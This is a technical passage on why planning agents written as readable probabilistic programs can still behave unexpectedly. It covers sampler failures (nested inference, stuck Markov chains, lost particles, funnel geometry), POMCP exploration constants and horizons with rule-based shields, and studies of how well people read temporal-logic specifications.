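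The expected weight of a path is then the same for every L, so a small L causes no bias. But averaging the exponentials makes the agent favor options with a small chance of a large reward. In the gamble between A and B, the agent picks B 99.98 percent of the time for every L, because this rule is the same as the clairvoyant rule. The sampler would be computing the written program correctly, so an auditor who objected to the gambling would have to change the program.

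Seaman and colleagues measured how the chaser's assumptions about the runner affected its success. A chaser that expected a naive runner caught a naive runner in 49 of 50 episodes and an evasive runner in 18 of 50. A chaser that expected evasion caught the evasive runner in 28 of 50, compared with those 18. With samples of this size, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in twenty.

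Their tests of the sample budget are less informative about behavior. They held K × L at 2,048 and tried seven ways of dividing it, from 2,048 chaser paths with one runner each to 4 chaser paths with 512 runners each. This took about four million calls to the route planner. Using more runners per path generally produced fewer outlying estimates, but the estimates became less robust with very few chaser paths. The paper reports no catch rates for these settings, so it doesn't show whether the division of the budget changed what the chaser did.

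### A chain that keeps its first explanation

Even without nesting, a sampler can give a wrong answer because it has explored too few of the program's possible executions. Markov chain Monte Carlo starts from one execution and repeatedly proposes a small random change, which it accepts or rejects according to the weights. The chain eventually visits every possibility in proportion to its probability, but that may take far longer than the agent has.

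Suppose a sign at the depot marks the shortcut as closed. The sign appears only if there is a flood, a fallen tree, or both. Each happens on one day in a thousand, independently of the other. Given the sign, the probability of a flood alone is just under 50 percent, as is the probability of a fallen tree alone. The probability of both is 0.05 percent.

A common type of chain picks one of the program's random choices at each step, redraws it from its original distribution, and keeps the change if the result still fits the observations. If such a chain starts with a flood, it has to add a fallen tree before it can remove the flood, because otherwise nothing would explain the sign. At each step, it picks the tree half the time and redraws it as "fallen" one time in a thousand, so it adds a tree about once in 2,000 steps. Half the time it then removes the tree instead of the flood, so the chain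 switches explanations about once in 4,000 steps.

In 95 percent of runs, a chain of 100 steps never leaves its first explanation, so the output gives either a flood or a tree a probability of 1, depending on where the chain started. The courier might then wait for the water to go down when it should have called someone to clear a tree. By default, WebPPL's Markov chain method takes no extra steps before its first recorded draw or between draws, so 100 draws cover only about 100 steps. Davis, the WebPPL user whose runs kept giving different confident answers, had a similar distribution. Exact enumeration gave two of his four possible values a probability of about 0.4 each.

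An engine that changed the flood and the tree in the same step would move between the explanations much more easily, and one that enumerated all four combinations wouldn't need a chain at all. But enumeration is impractical with 50 possible causes, which have about a quadrillion combinations. Whoever designs the sampler then has to know which causes are likely to replace each other and have it change those causes in the same step.

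### States with no particles

Planners for agents with hidden states often represent a belief as a set of particles, each one a guess about the state. After an observation, the planner gives more weight to particles that made the observation more likely. It then usually resamples, copying heavy particles and discarding light ones. A state with no particles has zero probability, and later observations cannot raise it because there is nothing to reweight.

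With 100 particles, a flood that has a probability of 0.001 appears in none of them in 90 percent of runs. Suppose the courier then hears a report of high water, and such a report is 1,000 times as likely on a flood day as on any other. Exact inference raises the probability of a flood to 50 percent, but no run of the particle method gives an answer near that. In 90 percent of runs, the method leaves the probability at zero. In another 9 percent, exactly one particle has a flood, and after reweighting it carries 1,000 of the 1,099 units of weight, so the courier puts the probability at 91 percent.

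The courier would need about 4,600 particles for a 99 percent chance that at least one includes the flood, and resampling could still lose it. If one of 100 equally weighted particles represents a flood, the simplest form of resampling drops it 37 percent of the time, even though the courier has learned nothing new. Other forms of resampling lose fewer particles, and an engineer can add new random guesses at each step. The courier's task code would look the same in all these cases.

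### Two ways to write one line

A sampler's difficulty can depend on wording that makes no difference to the program's meaning. The standard example comes from a study of coaching for a college admission test at eight American schools, which the statistician Donald Rubin analyzed in 1981. The estimated benefits ranged from −3 to 28 points, with standard errors between 9 and 18. In the usual model, the true effect at each school comes from a bell curve with an unknown mean, `mu`, and an unknown standard deviation, `tau`. A programmer can write this in either of two ways:

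```
var effect = gaussian(mu, tau);            // centered
var effect = mu + tau * gaussian(0, 1);    // non-centered
```

The two lines define the same distribution, but in the centered version the sampler has to explore `effect` directly, and the plausible range of `effect` depends on `tau`. For a school with a standard error of 10, the plausible effects have a standard deviation of 7.1 if `tau` is 10, but only 0.1 if `tau` is 0.1. The sampler has to explore both the wide mouth and the narrow neck of this funnel-shaped distribution.

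Stan's main sampler, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, simulates a puck sliding over a surface that is lower where the probability is higher. The simulation advances in small steps, and after a tuning period the step size is the same everywhere. Steps that suit the mouth of the funnel are about 70 times too large for the neck. When the puck gets near the neck, the simulation becomes unstable and the puck's energy, which should stay constant, rises sharply. Stan reports this as a divergence.

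A sampler that stays out of the neck draws too few small values of `tau`, so it exaggerates the differences among the schools. Suppose `mu` is 8 and a school has an estimated benefit of 28 with a standard error of 15. The model's best estimate for that school is 8.3 points if `tau` is 2 and 14.2 if `tau` is 10. That difference could easily change someone's decision about whether to pay for the school's program.

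In the non-centered version, the sampler explores the standardized quantity `gaussian(0, 1)`. For a school with a standard error of 10, the standard deviation of this quantity given the data is 1 when `tau` is 0.1 and 0.71 when `tau` is 10, so one step size works for both. But the non-centered version isn't always the better choice. If the standard error were 0.1, the standard deviation of the standardized quantity would shrink tenfold as `tau` rose from 1 to 10, while that of `effect` would hardly change, so the centered version would be easier to sample. An auditor could correctly judge the two versions equivalent by comparing the code, but she would need the data to tell which one the sampler could handle.

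### What the warnings miss

Divergences are useful because they often point to the region that the sampler failed to explore, but some failures don't produce them. If a distribution has two peaks, the sampler can move smoothly around one without a divergence and never come near the other. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo also needs quantities that vary continuously, so it can't by itself sample the courier's choice of road or whether a trip ends in a crash. Van de Meent and colleagues explain that it is hard to apply in general-purpose languages because a program may make a different number of random choices on each run.

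R-hat is a more widely applicable check that compares several chains with different starting points. It is roughly the square root of the ratio of the total variance of all the draws to the average variance within each chain. If the chains have all explored the same distribution, R-hat is close to 1, and statisticians now commonly ask for a value below 1.01.

Suppose a distribution has two equal peaks, at 0 and 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. If two of four chains get stuck at each peak, R-hat is about 5.9, which makes the problem obvious. If all four get stuck at the same peak, R-hat is about 1 and doesn't reveal that they missed the other. The chance of all four getting stuck at the same peak is 12.5 percent if each chain is equally likely to end up at either, and 66 percent if nine in ten starting points lead to the same one.

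R-hat can also fail to reveal that the chains have missed a rare state. If four chains each take 100 independent draws, there is a 67 percent chance that all four miss a state of probability 0.001, and they would still agree with one another. R-hat also can't detect the bias from nested inference. With 10 inner draws, every chain for the gambling agent would converge on picking B 97 percent of the time. A bad R-hat is still good evidence that something is wrong, but these errors can remain when the chains agree.

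### Bugs in the engines

Engines also contain ordinary programming errors. In *Testing Probabilistic Programming Systems* (2018), Dutta, Legunsen and colleagues studied 118 bugs already reported in Edward, Pyro and Stan. They then built ProbFuzz, a tool that generates random models from templates, translates each model into each system's language, and looks for crashes, invalid numbers and inaccurate answers. It found 67 previously unknown bugs. By publication, developers had accepted 51 of the researchers' fixes, some in the underlying libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow.

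Those counts describe software from 2018, so an auditor can't use them to determine how many bugs a current engine has. They do show that wide use hadn't been enough to find the errors, which weakens the argument that a shared solver needs testing only once. Sharing a solver still helps, because each accepted fix benefits every program that runs on the corrected version.

Sampling makes these bugs harder to notice. If an error causes an engine to return 52 percent instead of 50, a test with 100 independent draws can't reveal it, because the normal variation is about five percentage points. With 10,000 draws, the variation is half a point and the error is easy to detect. Comparing two engines helps only if they don't share the faulty library. Calibration tests and verified inference address the same problem more systematically.

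An engine can also return a normal-looking answer for a program that has no answer. In their textbook, Van de Meent and colleagues describe a model that draws x from a bell curve and then multiplies its weight by one over the height of the curve at x. The two cancel, so the total weight is infinite, as it is with a flat prior. A sampler that drew 1,000 values from the bell curve and reweighted them would still report a distribution, mostly between −3 and 3. With a million draws, the range would be closer to −5 to 5. Van de Meent and colleagues warn that nesting such a model inside another may make the outer program undefined too, and that the languages of 2018 offered no protection against this.

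## Planner settings and truncated horizons

An agent with a correct program and a bug-free engine can still act badly if one of its planner's settings is wrong. The exploration constant controls how soon the planner retries an action that has done poorly in simulation, and the horizon controls how far ahead it looks. Researchers have varied each setting while keeping the rest of the agent the same, so the effects on its behavior are fairly clear.

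### How POMCP chooses an action

POMCP (partially observable Monte Carlo planning) plans from the current situation for as long as time allows, then plans again after the next observation, instead of working out a policy for every situation. Silver and Veness presented it in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (2010) for problems too large for exact methods, including a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁵⁶ states. POMCP needs only a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns the next state, an observation and a reward (the utility of a single step). An agent's world model and utility function can serve as that simulator.

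The planner stores its belief as particles. For each simulation, it draws one at random, treats it as the true state, and plays out one possible future. It keeps a search tree whose branches are sequences of actions and observations, and records for each branch the number of simulations that have followed it and their average total reward. Each simulation adds one new node to the tree. Beyond the edge of the tree, the planner typically picks actions at random until later rewards count for too little to matter.

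When time runs out, POMCP takes the action with the highest average simulated return. After the real observation arrives, it simulates that action from randomly drawn particles and keeps the resulting states whose simulated observation matches the real one. A rare state can lose all its particles at this stage.

Inside the tree, the planner has to divide its simulations between the action that looks best and others that may only have been unlucky. It picks the action with the highest value of

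average total reward + c × √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of simulations that have reached this point in the tree and n is the number that then tried this action. The added term is a bonus for rarely tried actions, and the exploration constant c determines its size. Suppose there are two actions, and one is 100 points behind after a single simulation. If the leader's average stays the same, the planner returns to the trailing action after 9 simulations when c is 110, but only after about 820 when c is 40.

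People set c by hand. Silver and Veness proved that POMCP's estimates converge on the correct values if the belief is right and c is suitable. In their experiments, they set c to the difference between the highest and lowest total rewards from trial runs. A suitable value therefore depends on the utilities. In the original courier program, outcomes range from −2,000 to 10, a spread of 2,010. If c were set to that spread and the owner then raised the crash penalty to −20,000 without changing c, c would be only about a tenth of the new spread.

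### A tiger behind one of two doors

In *Identification of Unexpected Decisions in Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning*, Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli (2021) deliberately lowered the exploration constant, which they call W, to test whether they could detect the resulting mistakes. The correct value of W is the range of possible rewards.

In Tiger, a standard POMDP used as a test problem, an agent faces two doors, one hiding a treasure and the other a tiger. The reward is 10 for finding the treasure and −100 for finding the tiger. The agent can also listen for the tiger, which has a reward of −1 and gives the tiger's correct location 85 percent of the time. If p is the probability that a door hides the treasure, the expected utility of opening it is 110p − 100. That is −45 with no information, −6.5 after listening once, and 6.7 after listening twice with the same result, when p is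 about 0.97. Anyone who reads the program can work out that the agent should listen at least twice before opening a door.

The rewards span 110, so the correct W is 110. Mazzi and colleagues also tried 85, 65 and 40, with the same model and 32,768 particles each time. For each setting, they collected 50 logs of 1,000 runs and compared the decisions with the exact optimal policy, which they could compute for a problem this small. The average rewards in the table come from a separate test of 1,000 runs per setting in *Risk-aware shielding of Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning policies* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2023).

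| W | Wrong decisions | Average discounted reward per run |
|---|---|---|
| 110 (correct) | none | 3.70 |
| 85 | 0.04% | 3.60 |
| 65 | 2.0% | 3.27 |
| 40 | 23.7% | −4.17 |

The error rates in the 2021 paper (0.0004, 0.0203 and 0.2374) are fractions, although they appear under the heading "% errors". In one log with W at 40, 637 of 2,659 decisions were wrong, or 24 percent, and the 2023 paper describes the errors with W at 65 as about 2 percent of the data.

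With W at 65, most of the mistakes were opening a door without listening first. A likely reason is that the first simulations make listening seem slightly worse than opening a door at once, because they follow it with random actions that soon open a door blindly. The planner needs many more simulations to find that the agent can use what it hears, and with a low W it may not run enough of them.

The Tiger program is the same in all four rows of the table, so an auditor who read only the program couldn't tell an agent that never makes a mistake from one that gets one in four decisions wrong. Defenders of readable code can point out that POMCP made no wrong decisions in any of the 50 logs when its setting was correct, so a planner can follow a written policy faithfully. We can't use the other rows to estimate how often working agents go wrong, because the researchers injected the errors. They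 call a wrong setting a frequent mistake in practice but give no figures.

### Finding bad decisions in a log

Larger problems have no exact policy to compare with, so Mazzi and colleagues compare the agent's decisions with what an expert expects. The expert writes a rule template with some numbers left blank. In the Tiger template, the agent should listen if neither door's probability of hiding the treasure is above x, and open a door if its probability is at least y, where y must be more than 0.9. A constraint solver then finds the numbers that make the rule agree with as many logged decisions as possible.

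For the log with 637 wrong decisions, the solver set x to 0.847 and y to 0.966. These are close to the exact beliefs after listening once (0.85) and after listening twice with the same result (0.97). The particles presumably account for the small differences.

The agent's choices did not match the rule in 1,058 decisions, but some of these only just missed a threshold. In one harmless case, the agent listened when the probability was 0.8471, above the limit of 0.8470. The method therefore measures how far the agent's belief was from the nearest belief that satisfies the rule. It uses the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical probability distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. In one case the agent opened a door when the probability was only 0.5, which is 0.42 away from the rule's threshold by this measure, and in another when it was 0.86, which is 0.14 away. With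 a cutoff of 0.045, the method flagged exactly the 637 wrong decisions.

That perfect result depended partly on the cutoff, which the researchers tuned on logs with known right answers. An auditor of a larger agent wouldn't have such logs. The researchers tuned a general-purpose anomaly detector in the same way, but with W at 40 its average F1 score was 0.44, against 0.98 for the rule-based method. (The F1 score combines missed errors and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.) The detector assumes that anomalies are rare, which is a poor assumption when a quarter of the decisions are wrong. The rule-based method used the expert's knowledge that nobody should open a door without being fairly sure.

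The fitted rule is short and easy to read, but it describes the correct policy rather than this agent's behavior, partly because the expert required y to be above 0.9. Anyone who used the rule to predict the agent's decisions would be badly wrong about 24 percent of them.

### A robot at top speed

The same researchers also tested a robot that drives along a path of eight segments. Each segment is clear, lightly obstructed or heavily obstructed, but the robot gets only noisy observations of its condition. The segments have 6,561 possible combinations of conditions, and the researchers could not compute an exact policy. For each stretch of a segment, the robot chooses one of three speeds and receives a reward equal to the length of the stretch multiplied by 1, 2 or 3. The penalty for a collision is 100. At top speed, the probability of a collision is 2.8 percent on a clear segment, 11 percent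 on a lightly obstructed one and 25 percent on a heavily obstructed one.

The researchers set W to 90, but the correct value is 103. In 3,500 decisions, the fitted rule disagreed with the robot 33 times, and the method flagged four of these cases. In the worst one, the robot chose top speed although it gave each of the three conditions a probability of about a third. This carried a 12.9 percent risk of a collision and an expected loss of about 13. Top speed could earn at most 2.8 more than the lowest speed, which never causes a collision.

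Readable task code helps here because an auditor can tell from a few numbers in the model that the decision was bad, without solving the whole problem. But she would first have to find the decision in the log, and nothing in the model would have led her to expect it.

The method flagged only four of 3,500 decisions, but Mazzi and colleagues report in the 2023 paper that the number rose to 51 with W at 70 and 171 with W at 50. Collisions ended 9 of 100 runs with W at 70 and 31 of 100 with W at 50. With the correct setting, no run ended in a collision, but the method still flagged two decisions. The researchers think POMCP sometimes ran too few simulations to judge the risk properly.

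In another test, a robot had to decide which rocks were worth sampling. W mattered less there, so the researchers reduced the number of simulations instead. With 32,768 or more per decision, the robot never sampled a rock that the rule considered too doubtful. It sampled such rocks 15 times with 16,384 simulations and 237 times with 2,048. This error is more realistic than a wrong W because an engineer might cut simulations to save time. Going from 16,384 to 2,048 reduced the average computing time from about 14 seconds to 2.

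### Blocking actions before the search

The rules can also prevent bad decisions. *Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (2021), by the same three researchers, turns them into a shield, software that removes unacceptable actions before the planner starts its search. An action stays available if it has no rule, or if the current belief satisfies its rule or misses it by less than a set distance. POMCP then searches as usual, except that each simulation must start with one of the remaining actions. If none remain, the agent takes a default safe action, such as listening in Tiger.

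In the 2023 tests, the shielded Tiger agent earned an average of 3.70 at every setting. With W at 40, the shield blocked 647 actions to achieve this. With W at 90, the shield raised the driving robot's average reward from 18.0 to 22.7. Even at the correct setting, it raised the average from 24.7 to 26.0 by blocking only seven actions. With W at 50, the improvement was not statistically significant. The shield covered only top speed, and the robot was also choosing badly between the other two speeds.

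A shield is also readable code, so it too can mislead a reader. One version allows top speed if the probability of a clear segment is at least 0.910 or the probability of heavy obstruction is at most 0.011. The researchers required a collision risk below 5 percent, and a belief that just meets both thresholds satisfies that requirement. But because the rule needs only one condition to hold, a robot that assigns 99 percent to light obstruction and 1 percent to heavy obstruction may also drive at top speed, with a collision risk of 11 percent.

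The limit also applies to one decision at a time. A run has about 35 decisions, and if each carried a 5 percent risk, the probability of at least one collision would be 83 percent. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that the difficulty is more general. A classical shield, which rules out every bad event, can guarantee safety without blocking more than it has to, but no shield can fully keep both guarantees when a small probability of a bad event is acceptable.

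An expert also has to know what a sensible rule looks like. Mazzi and colleagues acknowledge that templates can build in the expert's biases and don't help when nobody knows the structure of the problem in advance. In *Active Generation of Logical Rules for POMCP Shielding* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2022), they reduce the amount of data needed by choosing which situations to put to the planner. Their shield for the driving robot reached its best performance after 10 runs instead of 35. The rules still had an F1 score of 0.79, because they sometimes predicted top speed when the robot went slower.

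### Asking the search tree for reasons

POMCP is a form of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a family of planners that record the simulations behind a decision in a tree. The tree should help an auditor explain the decision, but its thousands of counts and averages are hard to interpret. *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS* (An, Wang et al., 2025) translates a user's question into formal logic, searches the tree for evidence, and has a language model write the answer. *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lu, Bahavarnia et al., 2026) omits the logic, which experts have to adapt for each new task, and gives a language model the relevant statistics from the tree.

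Lu and colleagues tested their system with 21 questions about an agent that crosses a slippery frozen lake with holes in it. Fifteen of the answers passed every check, but the checks only established whether an answer mentioned the key facts. The paper's sample answer contradicts itself in a way that would worry an auditor. It says the agent went left because the alternatives were too risky and puts the risk of going down at 34.1 percent, but a few lines later it puts that risk at 78.4 percent and the risk of going left at 58.4 percent. If the 34.1 percent figure were right, going down would have been safer than going left.

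When the tree contains too few simulations to answer a question, the system runs more. The added simulations improve the estimate of what an alternative would have led to, but the agent didn't have them when it acted, so they could make a lucky choice look well reasoned. An auditor who wants to know why the agent acted as it did should therefore keep a copy of the tree from the time of the decision.

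Other researchers try to prove that a decision is right. *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (2026) calculates bounds from an unfinished search tree and can stop the search once the bounds prove which first action is best. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) combines an online planner with software that formally checks the resulting policy.

### What lies beyond the horizon

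An agent with the right exploration constant and plenty of simulations can still miss whatever happens after its planner stops looking. If no step has a reward above R_max, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, the rewards after the first H steps are worth at most

γ^H × R_max / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.99 and R_max at 1, the total discounted reward is at most 100. A 50-step horizon can leave out about 60 of that, and reducing the omitted part to at most 0.01 takes a horizon of about 917 steps. Silver and Veness ended their simulations when the discount fell below 0.01. With γ at 0.95, that happens after about 90 steps and leaves out at most 1 percent of the possible total.

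The formula gives an upper bound on the reward a planner ignores, which may be much more than the reward it loses by ignoring it. If all actions lead to the same rewards after step 50, a horizon of 50 does no harm. The planner chooses the wrong action if another action's advantage after the horizon outweighs its disadvantage before it.

Suppose the courier's shortcut no longer risks a crash but crosses a farm. An early delivery is still worth 10 and the safe road 5, but the farmer sends a bill for 40 that arrives at step 6. Ignoring discounting, a courier with a horizon of 5 values the shortcut at 10 and, with α at 1, takes it 99.3 percent of the time. A courier with a horizon of 6 values it at −30 and almost never takes it. Exact inference would not change the choice of the courier with the shorter horizon, because the bill arrives after that horizon ends.

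Replanning at every step doesn't help either. The bill first falls within the planning horizon at step 2, after the courier has crossed the farm. Replanning would help if the courier could still do something about the bill then, such as buying a permit for 1 before it arrives.

An auditor can't conclude from comparing the two horizons that 6 is long enough. If an insurer refunded the whole bill at step 7, the shortcut would be worth 10, but the courier with a horizon of 6 would still avoid it.

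### When a shorter horizon does better

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that an agent that has estimated its model from limited data can plan better by looking less far ahead than its computer allows. They distinguish the evaluation discount, which reflects how much the future really matters, from the planning discount, which the planner uses. Lowering the planning discount has much the same effect as shortening the horizon.

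With a planning discount of 0, the agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward in every state, so errors in its model of later states can't affect its choice. As the discount rises, more policies could be optimal, depending on how actions change the state. A problem with ten states and two actions has 1,024 policies, and at least 256 of them can be optimal when the discount is high enough. With more candidates, errors in the data are more likely to make a bad policy look best. This is the same problem as overfitting in statistics, where a flexible model fits the noise in a small data set.

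Jiang and colleagues proved a bound on the resulting loss. One part of the bound falls to zero as the planning discount approaches the evaluation discount, while the other increases with the planning discount and decreases with the amount of data. The bound is too loose for choosing a horizon. With ten states, two actions and an evaluation discount of 0.99, an agent that planned with that same discount would need about 270,000 observations of every action in every state before the bound, at 95 percent confidence, fell below 100, which is the maximum possible loss for any policy.

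Their experiments are more informative. They generated 1,000 random problems of this size and gave the agents between 5 and 50 sequences of ten random actions from which to estimate a model. The evaluation discount was 0.99, but the best planning discount averaged less than 0.65. A discount of 0.65 corresponds to a horizon of roughly three steps, and 0.99 to a hundred. The best discount rose as the agents got more data, and *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reproduced this result.

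To illustrate the trade-off, suppose the farmer sends a bill for only one shortcut trip in 200, but the bill is for 400. The shortcut is then worth 8 on average, more than the safe road. But the courier has records of only 20 trips, and there is a 9.5 percent chance that they include at least one bill, which would make the shortcut appear to be worth −10 or less. In that case a courier with a horizon of 6 wrongly avoids the shortcut, while one with a horizon of 5 still takes it. The shorter horizon works well here only because bills are rare. A courier with that horizon would also take the shortcut if every trip led to a bill for 40.

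A shorter horizon can also help when the simulator is accurate, because a limited set of simulations gives only a rough picture of the future. On the rock-sampling problem, Jiang and colleagues ran a tree search with 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulations per decision. An intermediate depth always worked best, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations. They adjusted the exploration constant separately for each depth, so a poor choice of that constant doesn't explain the result.

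*HaM-World* (2026) reports a similar result for learned world models. Its experiment changed only the horizon and kept the trained models fixed. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four control tasks. At 20 steps, performance on three tasks was 9 to 86 percent worse than at the standard 6, and planning took more than three times as long.

*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three versions of a learned world model on a navigation task. The version that predicted the next step most accurately was the worst for planning toward distant goals. The versions also differed in how much of the past they used, so accuracy may not have caused the difference in planning. The result still matters to an auditor who checks a world model by comparing its one-step predictions with records, because a model can do well on that test and still lead to bad long plans.

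### A horizon that anyone can read

Defenders of readable code can answer that a horizon is one line of a program, such as `var horizon = 5`. The courier that takes the shortcut across the farm is then following its written policy exactly, and the fault is in the program rather than the solver. The line also plainly means that nothing after step 5 counts, so an auditor can search the world model for later consequences. In the courier's case, she would quickly find the bill. Working out the effect of a line like `samples: 30` is much harder.

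This is a good reply when the delays are written in the program, but often they result from many small steps. Mazzi and colleagues tested a robot that has to cross 35 segments on a battery with ten units. Each segment uses one unit with probability 0.8, and charging stations are three to six segments apart. The robot receives a reward of 100 for reaching the end and no positive reward before that. From the start, a planner with a horizon of 30 would account for only the penalties for recharging and the risk of running out of power. An auditor has to work out from the length of the path that 30 is too short, because this isn't written in the model.

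The line may also make a planner's lookahead seem more careful than it is. With three actions and two observations, the number of possible histories grows sixfold with every step. POMCP adds one history to its tree per simulation, so 32,768 simulations can cover every history for at most five steps. It searches promising branches more deeply, but beyond the tree it picks actions at random. If the program gives a horizon of 90, most of those 90 steps may be random actions that the agent would never choose. The planner would then assign almost no value to a late reward that takes skill to reach.

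An auditor can sometimes show that a short horizon is harmless. Jiang, Singh and Tewari (2016), in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, identify properties of a problem that limit the loss from planning only a few steps ahead with an accurate model. Some of these properties depend only on the rewards, so the auditor could in principle calculate them from the utility function. She can also rerun the planner with a longer horizon to see whether its choice changes, although the refunded bill example shows that comparing two horizons may not be enough.

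A discount factor in the code can be ambiguous. The line `var discount = 0.6` might mean that the program's owner cares little about the future, or that the owner cares a great deal but an engineer found that 0.6 gave the best results with the available data. An auditor can't tell which without asking. The answer determines whether the value should change as the agent learns more. It should stay the same if it expresses the owner's preferences, but rise as the model improves if the engineer tuned it to a poor model.

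## How well people judge behavior from a readable specification

Even if the courier had a perfect solver, someone would still have to read its program and predict what the courier will do. Researchers have tested how well people can predict behavior from short, exact rules. The closest studies all used temporal logic, a notation for stating what must be true and when, rather than probabilistic programs.

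This limits how much the studies can show about an agent like the courier. A rule in temporal logic sorts behaviors into allowed and forbidden, so the reader has to check whether any allowed behavior is bad. When a program uses a utility function to rank behaviors, the reader has to work out which one ranks highest. That may be easier, because a loophole with lower utility than proper behavior does no harm, or harder, because the reader has to weigh probabilities. But the studies do test the belief, shared by supporters of readable task code, that people can foresee what a text permits if it is short and has an exact meaning.

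Rules that look sensible can allow behavior the programmer didn't intend. For example, a robot starts at home and is supposed to fetch a flag and bring it back. Its programmer writes that the robot must be at the flag at some point in the first 20 steps and at home at some point in the first 30. Because the robot is already at home at step 0, it satisfies the second rule before it moves, and it may fetch the flag and never return.

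### Approving rules that allow a loss

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, asked 62 adults to judge whether a rule ensured that the blue team would win a grid game of capture the flag. Each problem showed a map and a rule written in signal temporal logic, which adds numerical limits and time windows to words like "always" and "eventually". To win, blue had to reach the flag, carry it home and stay away from any red agents, which never moved. Participants could answer that every plan obeying the rule would win, that no plan could obey it, or that some plan obeying it would lose. Each person judged 30 cases after practice questions with feedback, and earned money for correct answers.

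Average accuracy was 45 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across participants. Guessing at random among the three answers would have given 33 percent accuracy, and approving every rule without reading it would have given about 50 percent, because half of the rules were valid.

The participants tended to approve rules whether or not they were valid. They were right significantly more often than wrong about valid rules, but wrong significantly more often than right about rules that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Wrongly approving a program is the more dangerous error for an auditor because the program goes into use, whereas she can recheck one she wrongly rejected.

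Unfamiliar symbols don't seem to be the main explanation. Participants saw some rules as formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees. They tended to prefer the English afterwards, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats. Rule length, which ranged from 17 to 49 symbols, made no significant difference either, though there was a slight trend toward more mistakes on complex rules.

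Participants also had little idea when they were wrong. They were only about a tenth of a standard deviation more confident in their correct answers than in their incorrect ones. The 13 who knew formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems) were very confident in both cases, with no significant difference, so an owner would learn very little from such an expert's confidence that a rule was safe. Familiarity with formal methods correlated weakly with higher scores.

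Before running the experiment, Siu and colleagues looked for earlier evidence. They found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal logic made systems interpretable. Three cited social science in support, and none had tested the claim on anyone other than its authors. In an interview with MIT News (2023), Siu said that researchers confuse having a precise meaning with being interpretable to humans. It would be easy to make the same mistake about the courier, because its sixteen lines define its choice probabilities exactly. That precision doesn't tell us what a reader will conclude.

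The 45 percent figure is not a fair estimate of the accuracy of a professional audit. Most of the participants were new to the notation, and Siu and colleagues point out that even experts in formal methods get little practice at checking rules by hand. They decline to extrapolate their results to the validation of real robots. On the other hand, real systems have much longer rules than those in the experiment, which were at most a paragraph long.

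### Making readers construct examples

In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's judgment with a method from teaching. They recruited 55 adults for a similar game, in which a blue agent had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming too close to a red player. Each person judged ten rules, this time choosing only between valid and invalid.

A control group only judged the rules. Two other groups also had to support their answers by drawing routes. They had to draw three winning routes that obeyed a rule to call it valid, or one losing route that obeyed it to call it invalid. For one of these groups, software checked that each route obeyed the rule.

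| Group | Accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the rules only | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Drew routes, no check | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes, with check | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65 percent, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, although drawing routes took people nearly twice as long. After the researchers excluded people who had given up, only 13 remained in the control group and 15 in the group with checked routes. With so few people, a gap of five points is compatible with a true difference anywhere from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 16. Drawing routes may therefore help somewhat, but a large improvement is unlikely.

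The exercise may also have misled people. A rule is invalid if it allows even one losing route, so drawing three winning routes doesn't prove that it is valid. If a tenth of the allowed routes lose, three routes picked at random will all win 73 percent of the time. Consistent with this explanation, people who wrongly approved an invalid rule were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed it than people who correctly rejected it. They had apparently understood the rule but considered only allowed routes that win.

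One participant took the opposite approach and imagined that the robot was trying to get caught, then checked whether the rule would stop it. An auditor of an agent with a utility function could similarly assume that the agent will choose whatever has the highest expected utility. This matters more for such an agent than for a robot that picks among the allowed routes at random. Even if only one route in a million exploits a loophole, a good solver will find it if it has the highest expected utility.

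The scores of 45 percent in the first experiment and 65 percent in the second can't be compared directly. Random guessing scores 33 percent with three answers and 50 percent with two. In the first experiment, a participant who recognized that a rule was invalid could still lose the point by giving the wrong reason. The second experiment used a different game and longer rules, of 43 to 97 symbols, and its analysis left out people who had given up. Accuracy in the second experiment also did not differ significantly between valid and invalid rules, so the tendency to approve bad rules may depend on how researchers set up the task.

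### What trained readers get wrong

Training helps, but some specific misunderstandings remain. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began studying these misunderstandings after two of the researchers attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker made a mistake while introducing linear temporal logic, a simpler relative of the logic in the two experiments, and the audience did not notice, even though they knew something about the subject.

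One study tested students in a university logic course and 29 researchers who had used the logic before. When translating short formulas into English, the researchers got 15 percent wrong and the students 23 to 24 percent. When writing formulas from English sentences, the researchers got 28 percent wrong and the students 47 percent. An auditor mostly has to read formulas, which is the easier task, but each formula in the study was only about a line long. If a specification had ten such lines and a reader had an independent 15 percent chance of misreading each one, she would read all ten correctly only about 20 percent of the time.

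Students often misread the word "until". In this logic, "red until green" means that the green light must eventually come on, but half of the students in one round and nine of 11 in another thought that red could stay on forever. The difference could matter for a courier with a rule to stay on the safe road until its frost lamp goes dark. If the lamp stays lit all day, the courier breaks the rule whatever it does, and many trained readers would not see why.

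Several people also read an "always" into a formula that didn't contain one. A formula meaning "if red is on, it will be on three steps later" applies only to the first moment unless the author writes "always" in front of it, but they read it as a rule for every moment.

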